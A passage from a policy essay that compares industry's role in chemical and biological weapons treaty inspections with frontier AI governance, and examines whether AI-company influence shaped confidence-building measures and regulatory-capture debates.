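In the most revealing trial inspection, at a Monsanto plant in Luling, Louisiana, in September 1990, the team included a Monsanto engineer who did not know the plant and whose job was to spy on it. In two and a half days of looking around and reading records, he learned enough about the production process to save a competitor significant time and money. The Office of Technology Assessment considered this a worst case, because he had no inspection duties and less supervision than the rest of the team. A competitor would probably find it easier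 to get such information by bribing an employee.

Tr ​ials also produced figures for the debate about what inspections would cost. The company that hosted the first American trial spent about $10,000 preparing for it, though industry representatives doubted that a real inspection would be so cheap. For the largest sites with secret defence work, the Pentagon estimated $200,000 to $500,000.

### How inspectors would protect trade secrets

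The treaty included several safeguards because industry had asked for them. A company can cover sensitive equipment and turn off its computers before inspectors arrive. It can ask them to analyse samples on site and to test only for the presence or absence of chemicals the treaty controls. For plants that handle the more dangerous commercial chemicals, the inspectors and the government also negotiate an agreement on which areas, records and sampling points are open, with the owners closely involved. If a plant uses a secret catalyst, for example, its managers can offer samples of the raw material and the finished product but not of the mixture in between. This lets the inspectors look for signs of nerve agent without learning what the catalyst is.

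This protection makes cheating a little easier. A violator might clean the production line before a visit, or make a closely related pesticide in the same reactor, which could make an on-site test inconclusive. The treaty therefore lets inspectors send a sample to an outside laboratory. The 1998 US law implementing the treaty barred samples from leaving the country and let the president refuse an inspection on national security grounds.

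### What industry gained, and what it resisted

In one respect the companies wanted more inspection than governments did. In June 1991 the CMA and its foreign counterparts proposed random inspections of every plant in the world capable of making chemical weapons or their ingredients. The existing draft concentrated on plants that already made certain "dual-use" chemicals, and most of those plants were in Western countries. The proposal suited the companies because it would have spread the burden of inspection to their competitors. It would also have made weapons production harder to hide in an ordinary factory.

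American negotiators at first favoured industry's suggestion to cover more plants, but they narrowed it after realising that it would open some highly sensitive military sites to routine inspection. Some developing countries also wanted narrower rules, to protect their young chemical industries. The final treaty covered more plants than the earlier draft but fewer than industry had suggested.

The companies were less willing to share information. They wanted to report production in broad ranges rather than exact figures, and to exempt anything they considered confidential from freedom of information requests. They also wanted legal protection in case an inspector was hurt, and looser American export controls on sales to countries that joined the treaty.

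The Arms Control Association's *The Chemical Weapons Convention* describes the resulting system as unique in the depth and breadth of its verification. It was more intrusive for private companies than any earlier arms treaty. But most commercial plants get two to five days' notice of routine inspections, and none of these plants has to accept more than two a year. With more than 25,000 plants to cover and at most 400 inspectors, any one plant was unlikely to be visited. In the Conference on Disarmament's *Explanatory Note on the draft Chemical Weapons Convention* (1992), the chairman of the talks called the rules for industry "not excessively ambitious" and said their purpose was steady confidence-building.

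A government with serious suspicions can demand a *challenge inspection* of any site in another member state, declared or not. The inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the treaty's 41-member Executive Council vote against it. *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024) says this power plays a crucial role in the treaty's effectiveness. That claim is hard to test because, as *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) points out, no government has ever used the power. The threat of inspection may deter cheating, or governments may be reluctant to accuse each other.

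Industry support was not enough to produce a treaty. The CMA had backed a ban for more than a decade before the talks succeeded in 1992, after the Cold War had ended and Iraq had used chemical weapons on a large scale against Iran. The companies contributed mainly by helping to make the inspection rules workable. They also helped win over the Senate in 1997, when they had a strong commercial reason to want ratification. Treaty members would stop selling certain chemicals to countries outside the treaty, and FAS's *Business backs the CWC* quotes the CMA's president warning of "hundreds of millions in overseas sales" lost if the United States stayed out.

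### The biological weapons protocol

The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) took effect in 1975 with no formal way to monitor compliance (Tucker 1998, *Strengthening the BWC*). In the mid-1990s member states began to negotiate a protocol to add one. It had three main parts: yearly declarations of sites that could make biological weapons, investigations when one state accused another, and visits to declared sites without any accusation.

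The Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America (PhRMA), the main American drug-industry association, accepted declarations and investigations but resisted routine visits. In a 1998 position paper quoted by BWPP, a network that monitors the biological weapons ban, PhRMA warned that on-site inspections could expose trade secrets, damage companies' reputations and make medicines more expensive. Seachrist, writing for a biotechnology news service, reported that business groups considered random and routine visits useless for catching violators.

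They had a point, since a company can use the same equipment to make a vaccine one day and a weapon the next. But according to the Harvard Sussex Program (2001), a research group on chemical and biological weapons, the visits were also meant to make any government considering cheating less certain that it could hide the evidence. Without routine visits, inspectors could have entered a site only after an accusation. The chemical treaty's challenge inspections have never been used, which suggests that such entries would have been rare.

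One proposal would also have made investigations harder to start. Three-quarters of the governing council would have had to vote for an investigation, whereas under the chemical treaty an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters vote against it. Three-quarters of a 41-member council is 31 votes, so eleven states could have stopped an investigation under the proposed rule by withholding their support, while under the chemical treaty eleven states can ensure that an inspection proceeds by refusing to block it.

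Drug companies also had secrets that were harder to protect. According to a presentation for diplomats on the website of UNODA (2021), a single *E. coli* bacterium weighs about a trillionth of a gram and can copy itself every 15 minutes. If a company has spent years developing a valuable strain, an inspector who took one cell could grow as much of it as a competitor needed. The layout of the production line may also be confidential. The companies were warier still because the State Department had badly handled a 1994 visit by Russian officials to a Pfizer plant in Indiana, which it had arranged under an agreement on biological weapons.

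The drug industry did not oppose all inspections. According to FAS's *Industry strongly supports CWC*, both PhRMA and the main biotechnology association supported joining the chemical treaty. But that treaty's strictest rules affected only a few drug companies, mainly makers of toxic cancer drugs, while the biological protocol was aimed at equipment that much of the industry used every day.

### Who killed the protocol?

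On 25 July 2001 the American ambassador, Donald Mahley, rejected the draft. He said it would not improve the ability to verify compliance and would put "national security and confidential business information at risk", according to USINFO (2001), a US government news service. He denied that drug company lobbying had decided the matter.

A denial from the official who announced the decision is weak evidence, and his statement included one of the industry's main concerns. The companies had also contributed to the problem he described by pressing for limits on what inspectors could see. Those limits weakened the draft, which Washington then rejected partly because it was too weak to catch cheats.

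The government had strong reasons of its own, however, because inspections could have exposed secret work on defences against biological weapons. In September 2001 The New York Times revealed that the CIA had built and tested a copy of a Soviet germ bomb and that the Pentagon had built a small germ factory from commercially available parts. Officials called the projects defensive but would have found them awkward to explain to foreign inspectors.

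*United States Rejects Protocol* (Rissanen, 2001) reported that Washington also rejected any further negotiation on such a protocol. If routine visits to drug companies had been the only obstacle, Washington could have asked to remove them. This suggests that industry made the rejection easier but did not cause it. Some hard-line non-aligned countries were no keener on a protocol than the United States, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Limits of Modest Progress*.

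American drug companies never did for the biological weapons treaty what Monsanto and others had done for the chemical weapons treaty. The national trial visit described in the UNODA presentation took place at a government-owned site. In 2004 CSIS, a Washington think tank, brought together more than a dozen industry scientists and managers to plan trial inspections of commercial sites, and cited the chemical industry as a model. By then there was no longer a protocol to improve. In 2025 NTI wrote that the convention still lacked robust ways to assess compliance, although it saw an opening for new talks.

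### Which case does AI resemble?

| | Chemical treaty | Biological protocol | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would companies lose trade if their country stayed out? | Yes | Probably not | Not at present |
| Was the restricted activity part of their business? | No longer | No | No for weapons, yes for frontier development |
| Could inspectors protect secrets? | Mostly | With difficulty | Partly |
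| Who had the final word? | Governments | Governments, above all the US | Governments |

The two earlier treaties also differed in other ways, including who was president when the talks ended, so we cannot isolate the effect of any one condition by comparing them.

On trade, AI developers currently resemble the drug companies. OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their models in China, so they would lose little there if an agreement failed. A treaty could change that. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports a comparison between chips and the chemical ingredients that the CWC controls. If members agreed not to supply advanced chips to non-members, an American developer that relied on chips made in Taiwan would want its government to join.

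Protecting secrets is a harder problem. A model's weights can be copied, as a bacterial strain can, but a tester can query a model without taking the weights, and a file that large is harder to smuggle out than a cell. Deciding what to look for is more difficult. Chemical inspectors can test for substances on an agreed list and ignore everything else, but no government has agreed a list of forbidden AI capabilities with its rivals. An evaluator who wants to know whether a company is training too capable a model may need to see its methods, code and results.

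AI has a practical advantage over both cases because only a handful of companies train the most capable models. Inspectors could work in all of them permanently instead of visiting a small sample of plants. Like the chemical companies of 1991, leading AI developers that accept inspection have an interest in their competitors facing it too. Amodei's request for a waiting period that applies to everyone is similar to the CMA's request for inspections everywhere.

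Governments could be a bigger obstacle to inspections than companies. The US government narrowed the chemical inspections to protect military sites and rejected the biological protocol partly to protect secret research. As armed forces and intelligence agencies use frontier models more, they will have similar reasons to keep foreign inspectors away from the models, even if the developers are willing to let them in.

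The main difference is in what the rules would restrict. A chemical company could accept the CWC and go on selling almost everything it had sold before, and a drug company could have done the same under the protocol. AI developers could accept a ban on using AI to make biological weapons just as easily. But a limit on frontier development would delay or prevent their next model, which is their main product.

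How far governments can rely on companies' advice depends on what the companies stand to gain and whether the advice can be checked. Chemical companies advised on how to detect weapons they did not want to make, and their trials gave governments a way to check the advice. The company staff who helped write the 2023 list offered no such check. An AI company could offer one for its advice on inspections, for instance by letting a test team try to steal secrets during a trial visit. But if it advises on how capable a model may become before training must stop, it is advising on its own future sales, and a trial inspection cannot show whether the limit is in the right place.

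## Do lists shaped by companies favour cheap measures over limits on development?

The charge against the 2023 list comes down to four claims:

1. AI companies helped to choose the measures.
2. The measures cost those companies little.
3. Measures that would have cost them more, such as limits on development, are missing.
4. Company influence is the reason they are missing.

The first claim is documented, since OpenAI co-hosted the workshop and ten of the 23 authors worked for AI companies. The others need evidence, and the claim about influence is the hardest to establish because a list can lack limits on development for reasons unrelated to its authors.

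### Who makes the charge?

Most research on industry influence on AI concerns domestic laws, so its findings may not carry over to a list of voluntary measures between states. Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, interviewed 17 experts from government, universities and civil society about American AI policy. In 15 of the interviews, the experts named agenda-setting, which means shaping which problems and remedies officials consider, as an important channel of influence. One expert gave the example of companies hosting workshops for policymakers to frame which harms matter most. Others worried that companies were turning their own voluntary practices into the default for regulation.

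The 2023 workshop fits that description fairly well. A company hosted it, and several of its measures closely resemble promises companies were making to the White House at the time.

Wei and colleagues use "regulatory capture" only when industry influence on policymakers leads to a policy that harms the public interest. The 2023 list is not a policy, and no state publicly endorsed it, so companies at most set the agenda by narrowing the options that governments might later consider. Most of the people Wei and colleagues interviewed did not think that American AI policy had been captured, although many worried about how much influence the industry had. The researchers did not approach anyone who worked for a developer of general-purpose AI, so the study lacks the companies' perspective.

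Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) are much harsher in *Big AI’s Regulatory Capture*. They identified 27 patterns of corporate capture and found 249 cases of them in 100 articles published around the final talks on the EU's AI Act and the AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France. The most common kinds were narratives such as "regulation stifles innovation" and violations or contentious readings of existing law. The count reflects how often such behaviour was reported and doesn't show how often it changed a rule.

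*Brainrot* (2026) compares the role of corporate-led initiatives in setting AI safety priorities to regulatory capture, and argues that the dangers of deskilling and addiction are overlooked.

*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) describes companies asking the US government for lighter regulation in exchange for voluntary cooperation, and citing geopolitical rivalry as the reason. If officials accept, a voluntary confidence-building measure is no longer a harmless first step, because they have given up a binding rule to get it.

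### When does an act prove sincerity?

A measure that requires little sacrifice, such as a hotline, can still work when both sides want to avoid an accident. Sacrifice matters more when a company asks others to believe its claims about itself.

Suppose a company can take some step, such as publishing a report, to show that it is serious about safety. Let *b* be the benefit of being believed. The step separates sincere companies from insincere ones only if

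cost to a sincere company < *b* < cost to an insincere company

If the benefit is lower than both costs, no company takes the step. If it is higher than both, every company takes the step, so outsiders learn nothing from it.

A system card usually fails this test. Suppose, using invented figures, that being believed is worth $20 million to a company in customers and goodwill. A sincere company spends $2 million on its card, because it has already run most of the tests. An insincere company, which has a dangerous result to hide, spends the same $2 million and also runs a 10 per cent risk of a $1 million fine, the most that California's SB 53 allows for one violation. Its expected cost is $2.1 million. Both companies come out well ahead, so both publish.

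The card would separate them only if the expected penalty for lying exceeded $18 million. If a liar had a 10 per cent chance of getting caught, the penalty itself would have to exceed $180 million. If outsiders could repeat the tests and catch nine lies in ten, a penalty of just over $20 million would be enough, and a company could easily lose that much in sales if its customers found out.

A verified pause in training is a more promising way for a company to show that it is sincere. Suppose six weeks without training costs any frontier developer $300 million in lost sales and competitive position. A sincere company uses the time for safety work that it values at $200 million, perhaps because it expects to avoid an accident, so its net cost is $100 million. An insincere company doesn't value the safety work, so its net cost is the full $300 million. If being believed is worth $200 million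 to either company, only the sincere one pauses.

Without verification, announcing a pause is not reliable evidence of sincerity, because an insincere company can announce one and secretly keep training. If the bluff would earn the company $200 million, and a 10 per cent chance of exposure would put $500 million at risk, the expected cost of bluffing is only $50 million.

Even a verified pause may prove little if the company has a comfortable lead. An insincere company will pause too if its lead means that six weeks costs it only $150 million, or if rewards from investors or governments raise the benefit of pausing above $300 million. Anthropic's six-week delay to its next model is hard to interpret because its shares rose on the morning of the announcement and critics say it was ahead of its rivals.

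Horowitz and Scharre make a less formal version of this point about armed forces in their 2021 CNAS report. They argue that public statements about the importance of testing military AI would carry more weight if states also invested heavily in testing. Statements that clearly contradict a state's behaviour can "ring hollow" and weaken the norm they were meant to support.

### What would the 2023 measures cost?

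The table rates the eight measures for a large AI developer, based on rough judgement. The last column covers whether an outsider could catch a false or incomplete claim, which is harder than seeing whether the company took part.

| Measure | Cost to a company | Could outsiders catch a false claim? |
|---|---|---|
| Crisis hotlines | Almost none, because states run them | Rarely |
| Incident sharing | Low for minor failures, possibly high for serious ones | Only if a victim or an insider speaks up |
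| System cards | Low | Partly for released models, hardly at all for unreleased ones |
| Content provenance and watermarks | Low to moderate | Mostly, by running a detector on the content |
| Policies and procedures | None as written, because the list asks this only of states | Rarely, without access to internal decisions |
| Collaborative red teaming | Moderate | Yes, as far as the company gives access |
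| Table-top exercises | Very low | There is little to check |
| Dataset and evaluation sharing | Low, and it can save money | Yes, by running the tests |

None of these measures would require a company to delay a model. The claim that the list costs companies little is therefore mostly right.

Incident sharing and joint red teaming are partial exceptions. A careful company that has two minor incidents a year loses little by reporting them, while a reckless one with 20 serious incidents invites lawsuits. Honest reporting therefore does the most harm to the companies with the most to hide, which is what a good signal requires. But the reckless company can stay silent, and outsiders usually cannot tell its silence from a good safety record. An article in Lawfare makes a related point about AI and international stability, that lying is easier when a technology leaves little evidence of planned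 wrongdoing. Incident sharing is currently one of the weakest signals on the list, but it could become one of the strongest if someone could check for missing reports.

Companies' behaviour since 2023 roughly matches the ratings. They have done well on watermarking, but OpenAI and Anthropic never signed their binding agreement to test each other's models.

### Which costlier measures are missing?

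Shoker and colleagues say that their list is "not exhaustive", so leaving a measure out does not mean that they rejected it. But they knew of at least one measure that is more burdensome for companies. Their introduction mentions that AI labs had already delayed releasing models until they had sufficient safeguards. The proceedings present this only as an example of what labs already do, though it could easily have become a confidence-building measure. A company could, for instance, announce that it was holding back a model and explain what would have to change before release.

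The list also omits the outside audits and measurements of computing power that the 2020 report on verifiable claims recommended exploring, and it has no counterpart to the UN's category of military constraint.

### Lists that companies did not write

If company authors were the main reason that the 2023 list has no limits on development, lists by other people should have some. Horowitz and Scharre's list does not support that explanation. Neither of them worked for an AI company, but they set aside arms control, including agreements not to research or develop certain weapons, as a worthwhile topic beyond the scope of their report.

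Horowitz and Scharre include some limits on use, such as agreements on geographic areas that autonomous systems must stay out of and "rules of the road" for how the systems behave elsewhere. They also explain that states tend to avoid stricter promises because a country that cut back its military AI, trusting a code of conduct, would be exposed if its rivals cheated. They think this would especially worry democracies, which are more likely to keep the agreements they sign. Horowitz and Scharre expect the incentives to favour an informal code over one that leads countries to restrain their capabilities.

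Another reason is that researchers in this field often think the danger lies in how people use AI. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, for instance, predicts that psychology and organisational behaviour will shape how people engage with AI, and how that affects nuclear risk, more than the technology itself will. Researchers who hold that view will naturally propose measures about behaviour.

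For comparison, the ten measures suggested in Puscas's 2024 report for UNIDIR do include limits, such as an agreement not to use AI in certain high-risk settings and a code of conduct for autonomous weapons that could set red lines. None of the ten would limit how capable a model may become or how fast a company may train one.

The state delegates who rated these suggestions gave the agreement on high-risk uses 3.6 out of 4 for impact, the highest score of any option, and 3.2 for political acceptability. Publicly committing to write a national AI strategy scored 3.3 for impact and 3.7 for acceptability. The delegates, who did not work for AI companies, thus found the less demanding measure more acceptable, even though they expected it to achieve less. But 3.2 is still a respectable score, so the 2023 paper could have proposed a limit on use without straying far from what some governments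 would consider.

Microsoft helps to fund UNIDIR's work on AI, so the institute's report has some company money behind it. Microsoft also employed one of the 2023 authors. But nine governments fund the same programme, and Puscas included limits on use despite Microsoft's funding.

The most recent comparison, the dialogue and incident channel that the United States and China agreed on in September 2026, came from governments and would not limit development either. Two years earlier, Lonergan recalls, the two countries agreed on a narrow limit by affirming the need for humans to control any decision to use nuclear weapons. That restricts what a government may hand over to AI, but not what anyone may build. On the morning of the September summit, according to Roytburg, President Trump wrote that he wanted to leave super intelligence "exactly where it is" and claimed that China agreed.

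### Did company influence make the difference?

Company influence is a weak explanation for the lack of limits on development, because academics, a UN researcher and two governments also left such limits out. States have avoided limits on their own capabilities since long before OpenAI existed, and confidence-building measures became popular partly because they don't require them.

Companies do sometimes propose limits. OpenAI's leaders suggested a cap on the growth of AI capabilities three months before the 2023 list appeared, and Anthropic's chief executive has since asked for a law that could block training. The clearest example of a limit from outside companies is the 2024 Beijing statement against AI systems that improve themselves without human approval, whose signatories were mostly academics. It suggests that people outside companies may find it easier to write a limit into a joint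 text.

However, states' reluctance is partly connected to company influence. Wei and colleagues report that companies regularly tell American officials to avoid regulating general-purpose AI so that the country can win an "AI arms race" with China. If officials believe this, a company can help keep limits off a list without attending the workshop. This influence is hard to measure because many officials would have worried about China anyway.

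The charge is stronger for measures that would burden companies but not states. A government gives up no military power if OpenAI accepts an outside auditor, reports how much computing power it uses, or publishes who decides whether to release a model. State reluctance is therefore a poor explanation for leaving these measures out.

The 2020 report, which did recommend work on audits and computing power, had a smaller share of company authors, about a quarter compared with more than two-fifths in 2023. That fits the charge, but two reports with different purposes are too few to establish a pattern. Notes from the 2023 breakout groups might settle the question. The charge would be much more convincing if they showed that academics proposed company audits and company staff objected.

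### The opposite charge

Other critics accuse AI companies of wanting too much regulation. In August 2026, David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser, repeated his claim that Anthropic's strategy is regulatory capture. According to *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’* (Kahn, 2026), Sacks argues that Anthropic uses fear of AI to win strict rules that only Anthropic can easily follow, which would eliminate start-ups and open models as competitors. He compared an AI regulator to the DMV, the state offices that issue American driving licences, and predicted long queues of models waiting for approval, which he said would handicap the United States against China. He considers frontier AI "too powerful to centralize".

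In the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* (2026), Eric Miller, a technology and regulatory adviser, asks readers to imagine that companies with patented drugs designed the approval process for cheap generic copies and made it so expensive that no generic reached the market. He thinks mandatory testing would keep small AI developers out of the market in the same way, because a ten-person start-up can't afford the testers and compliance staff that Anthropic can.

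A safety law that costs every developer the same amount takes a larger share of revenue from smaller companies. In August 2026 Anthropic's revenue was running at about $65 billion a year. If compliance cost $50 million a year, Anthropic would spend less than 0.1 per cent of its revenue on it, while a rival with annual revenue of $600 million would spend more than 8 per cent.

Amodei replied on X that Anthropic tries "very hard to make proposals that disadvantage (slow down) frontier AI companies" and help their smaller competitors. He pointed out that many of the rules Anthropic has supported exempt companies with low revenue or training spending, or apply only to the most advanced models. He accepted that AI tends to concentrate economic power because it needs so much compute, and said he wanted rules that leave room for open models.

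This is a good answer to Miller's example, because a ten-person start-up would normally fall below such thresholds. It is less reassuring for a company just above them, like the rival with $600 million. An exemption also helps an open developer only until its model can compete at the frontier.

Kahn sides with Amodei and points out that San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants despite its food safety rules. That is a fair reply to anyone who thinks all regulation destroys competition. But restaurants are much cheaper to open than frontier AI companies, and there are so few frontier AI companies that losing even one or two would matter.

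People who accuse others of capture may have interests of their own. Wei and colleagues question the sincerity of some accusations made by companies, citing statements by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and by Hugging Face's Clément Delangue. Investors in small AI companies have reasons to oppose strict rules for frontier models, as do businesses built on open models.

*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that officials who know they lack expertise seek it from dominant technology companies, which have their own interests. This reliance could lead to weak rules or strict ones, depending on which suits the companies giving the advice.

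### How could we tell the charges apart?

A company that prefers measures that demand little of it would publicly support disclosure and try to weaken or delay anything stricter. A company that wanted to burden its rivals would support strict rules with high fixed costs and oppose exemptions for smaller competitors. A company's private lobbying is better evidence of its motives than its speeches, because it has less reason to protect its image in private.

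Evidence on lobbying mostly supports the charge that companies favour cheap measures. According to Wei and colleagues, many companies that support AI regulation in public are much less supportive in private. Most of the experts they interviewed feared that regulatory capture would lead to weak rules or none. Only three discussed companies using regulation against competitors. One thought companies did not yet have this goal, because AI developers had not managed to commercialise their products. The interviews took place in early 2024, and Anthropic's revenue has since made that argument out of date. Another of the three argued that rules make little difference to competition when a training run already costs billions of dollars.

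*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) is useful evidence here because it opposes a central AI regulator but still finds that, in recent decades, technology companies have been "remarkably unlikely" to lobby for rules that would keep out competitors. Large firms have more often used existing rules to their advantage. The paper also warns that other groups threatened by AI, such as lawyers, schools and media companies, could try to influence a central regulator.

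The 2023 list gives little support to the charge that such lists burden rivals. Shoker and colleagues noted that small developers might be unable to afford watermarking, and recommended open standards and free detection tools to lower the cost. They also hoped that shared datasets would help small labs test their models.

Later events should provide better evidence. If Anthropic fell behind its competitors and still supported the same rules, it would be hard to argue that it had only wanted to protect its lead. If it began to ask for exceptions once a rule delayed its own products, that would support both groups of critics. If the leading companies gained value after a strict law passed while smaller rivals lost it, investors would evidently expect the law to reduce competition.

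### Do the 2026 proposals answer the critics?

Amodei's plan for pacing is strong evidence against the charge that companies offer only transparency. It suggests that testers should be able to block a company's training, which a company that wanted to avoid restrictions would have little reason to propose.

However, a company gives up little by making a proposal unless it becomes law. Amodei can ask for long waiting periods knowing that the White House is unenthusiastic about slowing down. Anthropic's own actions are better evidence. Its 14-day wait costs little, but the six-week delay to its next model and the pause in general releases of new frontier models probably cost more. OpenAI's two pauses in 2026 may also have been expensive, but they are weaker evidence because outsiders could not verify them at the time.

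The plan would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, so a company well behind could advance at full speed until it got close. The plan would therefore tend to help distant rivals catch up, contrary to what Sacks fears. But among the leaders, equal waiting periods would tend to preserve the existing order, which benefits whichever company is ahead.

A regulator with the power to block releases would have good reason to be stricter with open models, because nobody can recall them after release. This would also help Anthropic and OpenAI. Export controls on chips would similarly hold back their Chinese competitors. Both policies may be justified on safety grounds and also benefit the companies commercially, so a company's motive can't be inferred from the policy alone.

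The proposals address the complaint about cheap measures better than the complaint about competition. Amodei could strengthen his case by supporting public funding for smaller developers' tests, or fees that rise with revenue. Either would remove much of the advantage large companies get from fixed costs.

### What would reduce the conflict of interest?

The simplest remedy is better disclosure, which helps readers judge a list but does not improve it. The 2023 proceedings name the authors' employers and describe some of their contributions, but readers also need to know who paid for the workshop, who proposed each measure and who objected to it. Workshops often promise confidentiality so that people will speak freely, as UNIDIR's did, but organisers could still publish positions by sector. They could report, for example, that two company participants opposed audits, without naming anyone.

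A stronger option is to let companies give evidence but keep them out of the drafting. They would explain, preferably in writing, what their models can do and which measures would be impractical. People without a stake in the outcome would then decide what to include. Governments worked roughly this way on chemical weapons, where companies gave advice and helped rehearse inspections but diplomats made the final decisions.

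Independent drafters would need to be able to argue with the companies' engineers. One expert told Wei and colleagues that companies like to fight over technical details, and compared arguing with them to arguing with the military about its own statistics. Universities might not be independent enough, because researchers often rely on companies for funding and computing power. In ten of the 17 interviews, experts named academia as a channel of industry influence. Wei and colleagues therefore recommend building technical expertise in government and civil society and giving the field independent funding.

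Birhane and colleagues draw lessons from campaigns against tobacco, drug and oil companies, and call for binding rules on contacts between government and industry. Rules that put those contacts on the record would be sensible for AI. But keeping AI companies at a distance, as with tobacco companies, would be a mistake at present, because they are often the only ones who know what an unreleased model can do.

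Outside verification is the most valuable remedy because it works whatever the companies' motives were when they helped write the list. It raises the chance that a company gets caught in a lie, which makes it easier to tell honest companies from dishonest ones. For example, if evaluators could search a developer's internal records for unreported incidents, hiding an incident would become risky, and incident sharing would go from one of the weakest measures on the 2023 list to one of the strongest.

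Verification creates a conflict of interest if the company chooses and pays the evaluator, because an evaluator that depends on one developer for most of its income has a reason to be lenient. A public body could reduce this problem by assigning evaluators and paying them from a levy on all frontier developers. Chinese officials would find a joint US-Chinese team, or evaluators from a country both governments trust, more persuasive than an American body, but the US government would find either option much harder to accept.
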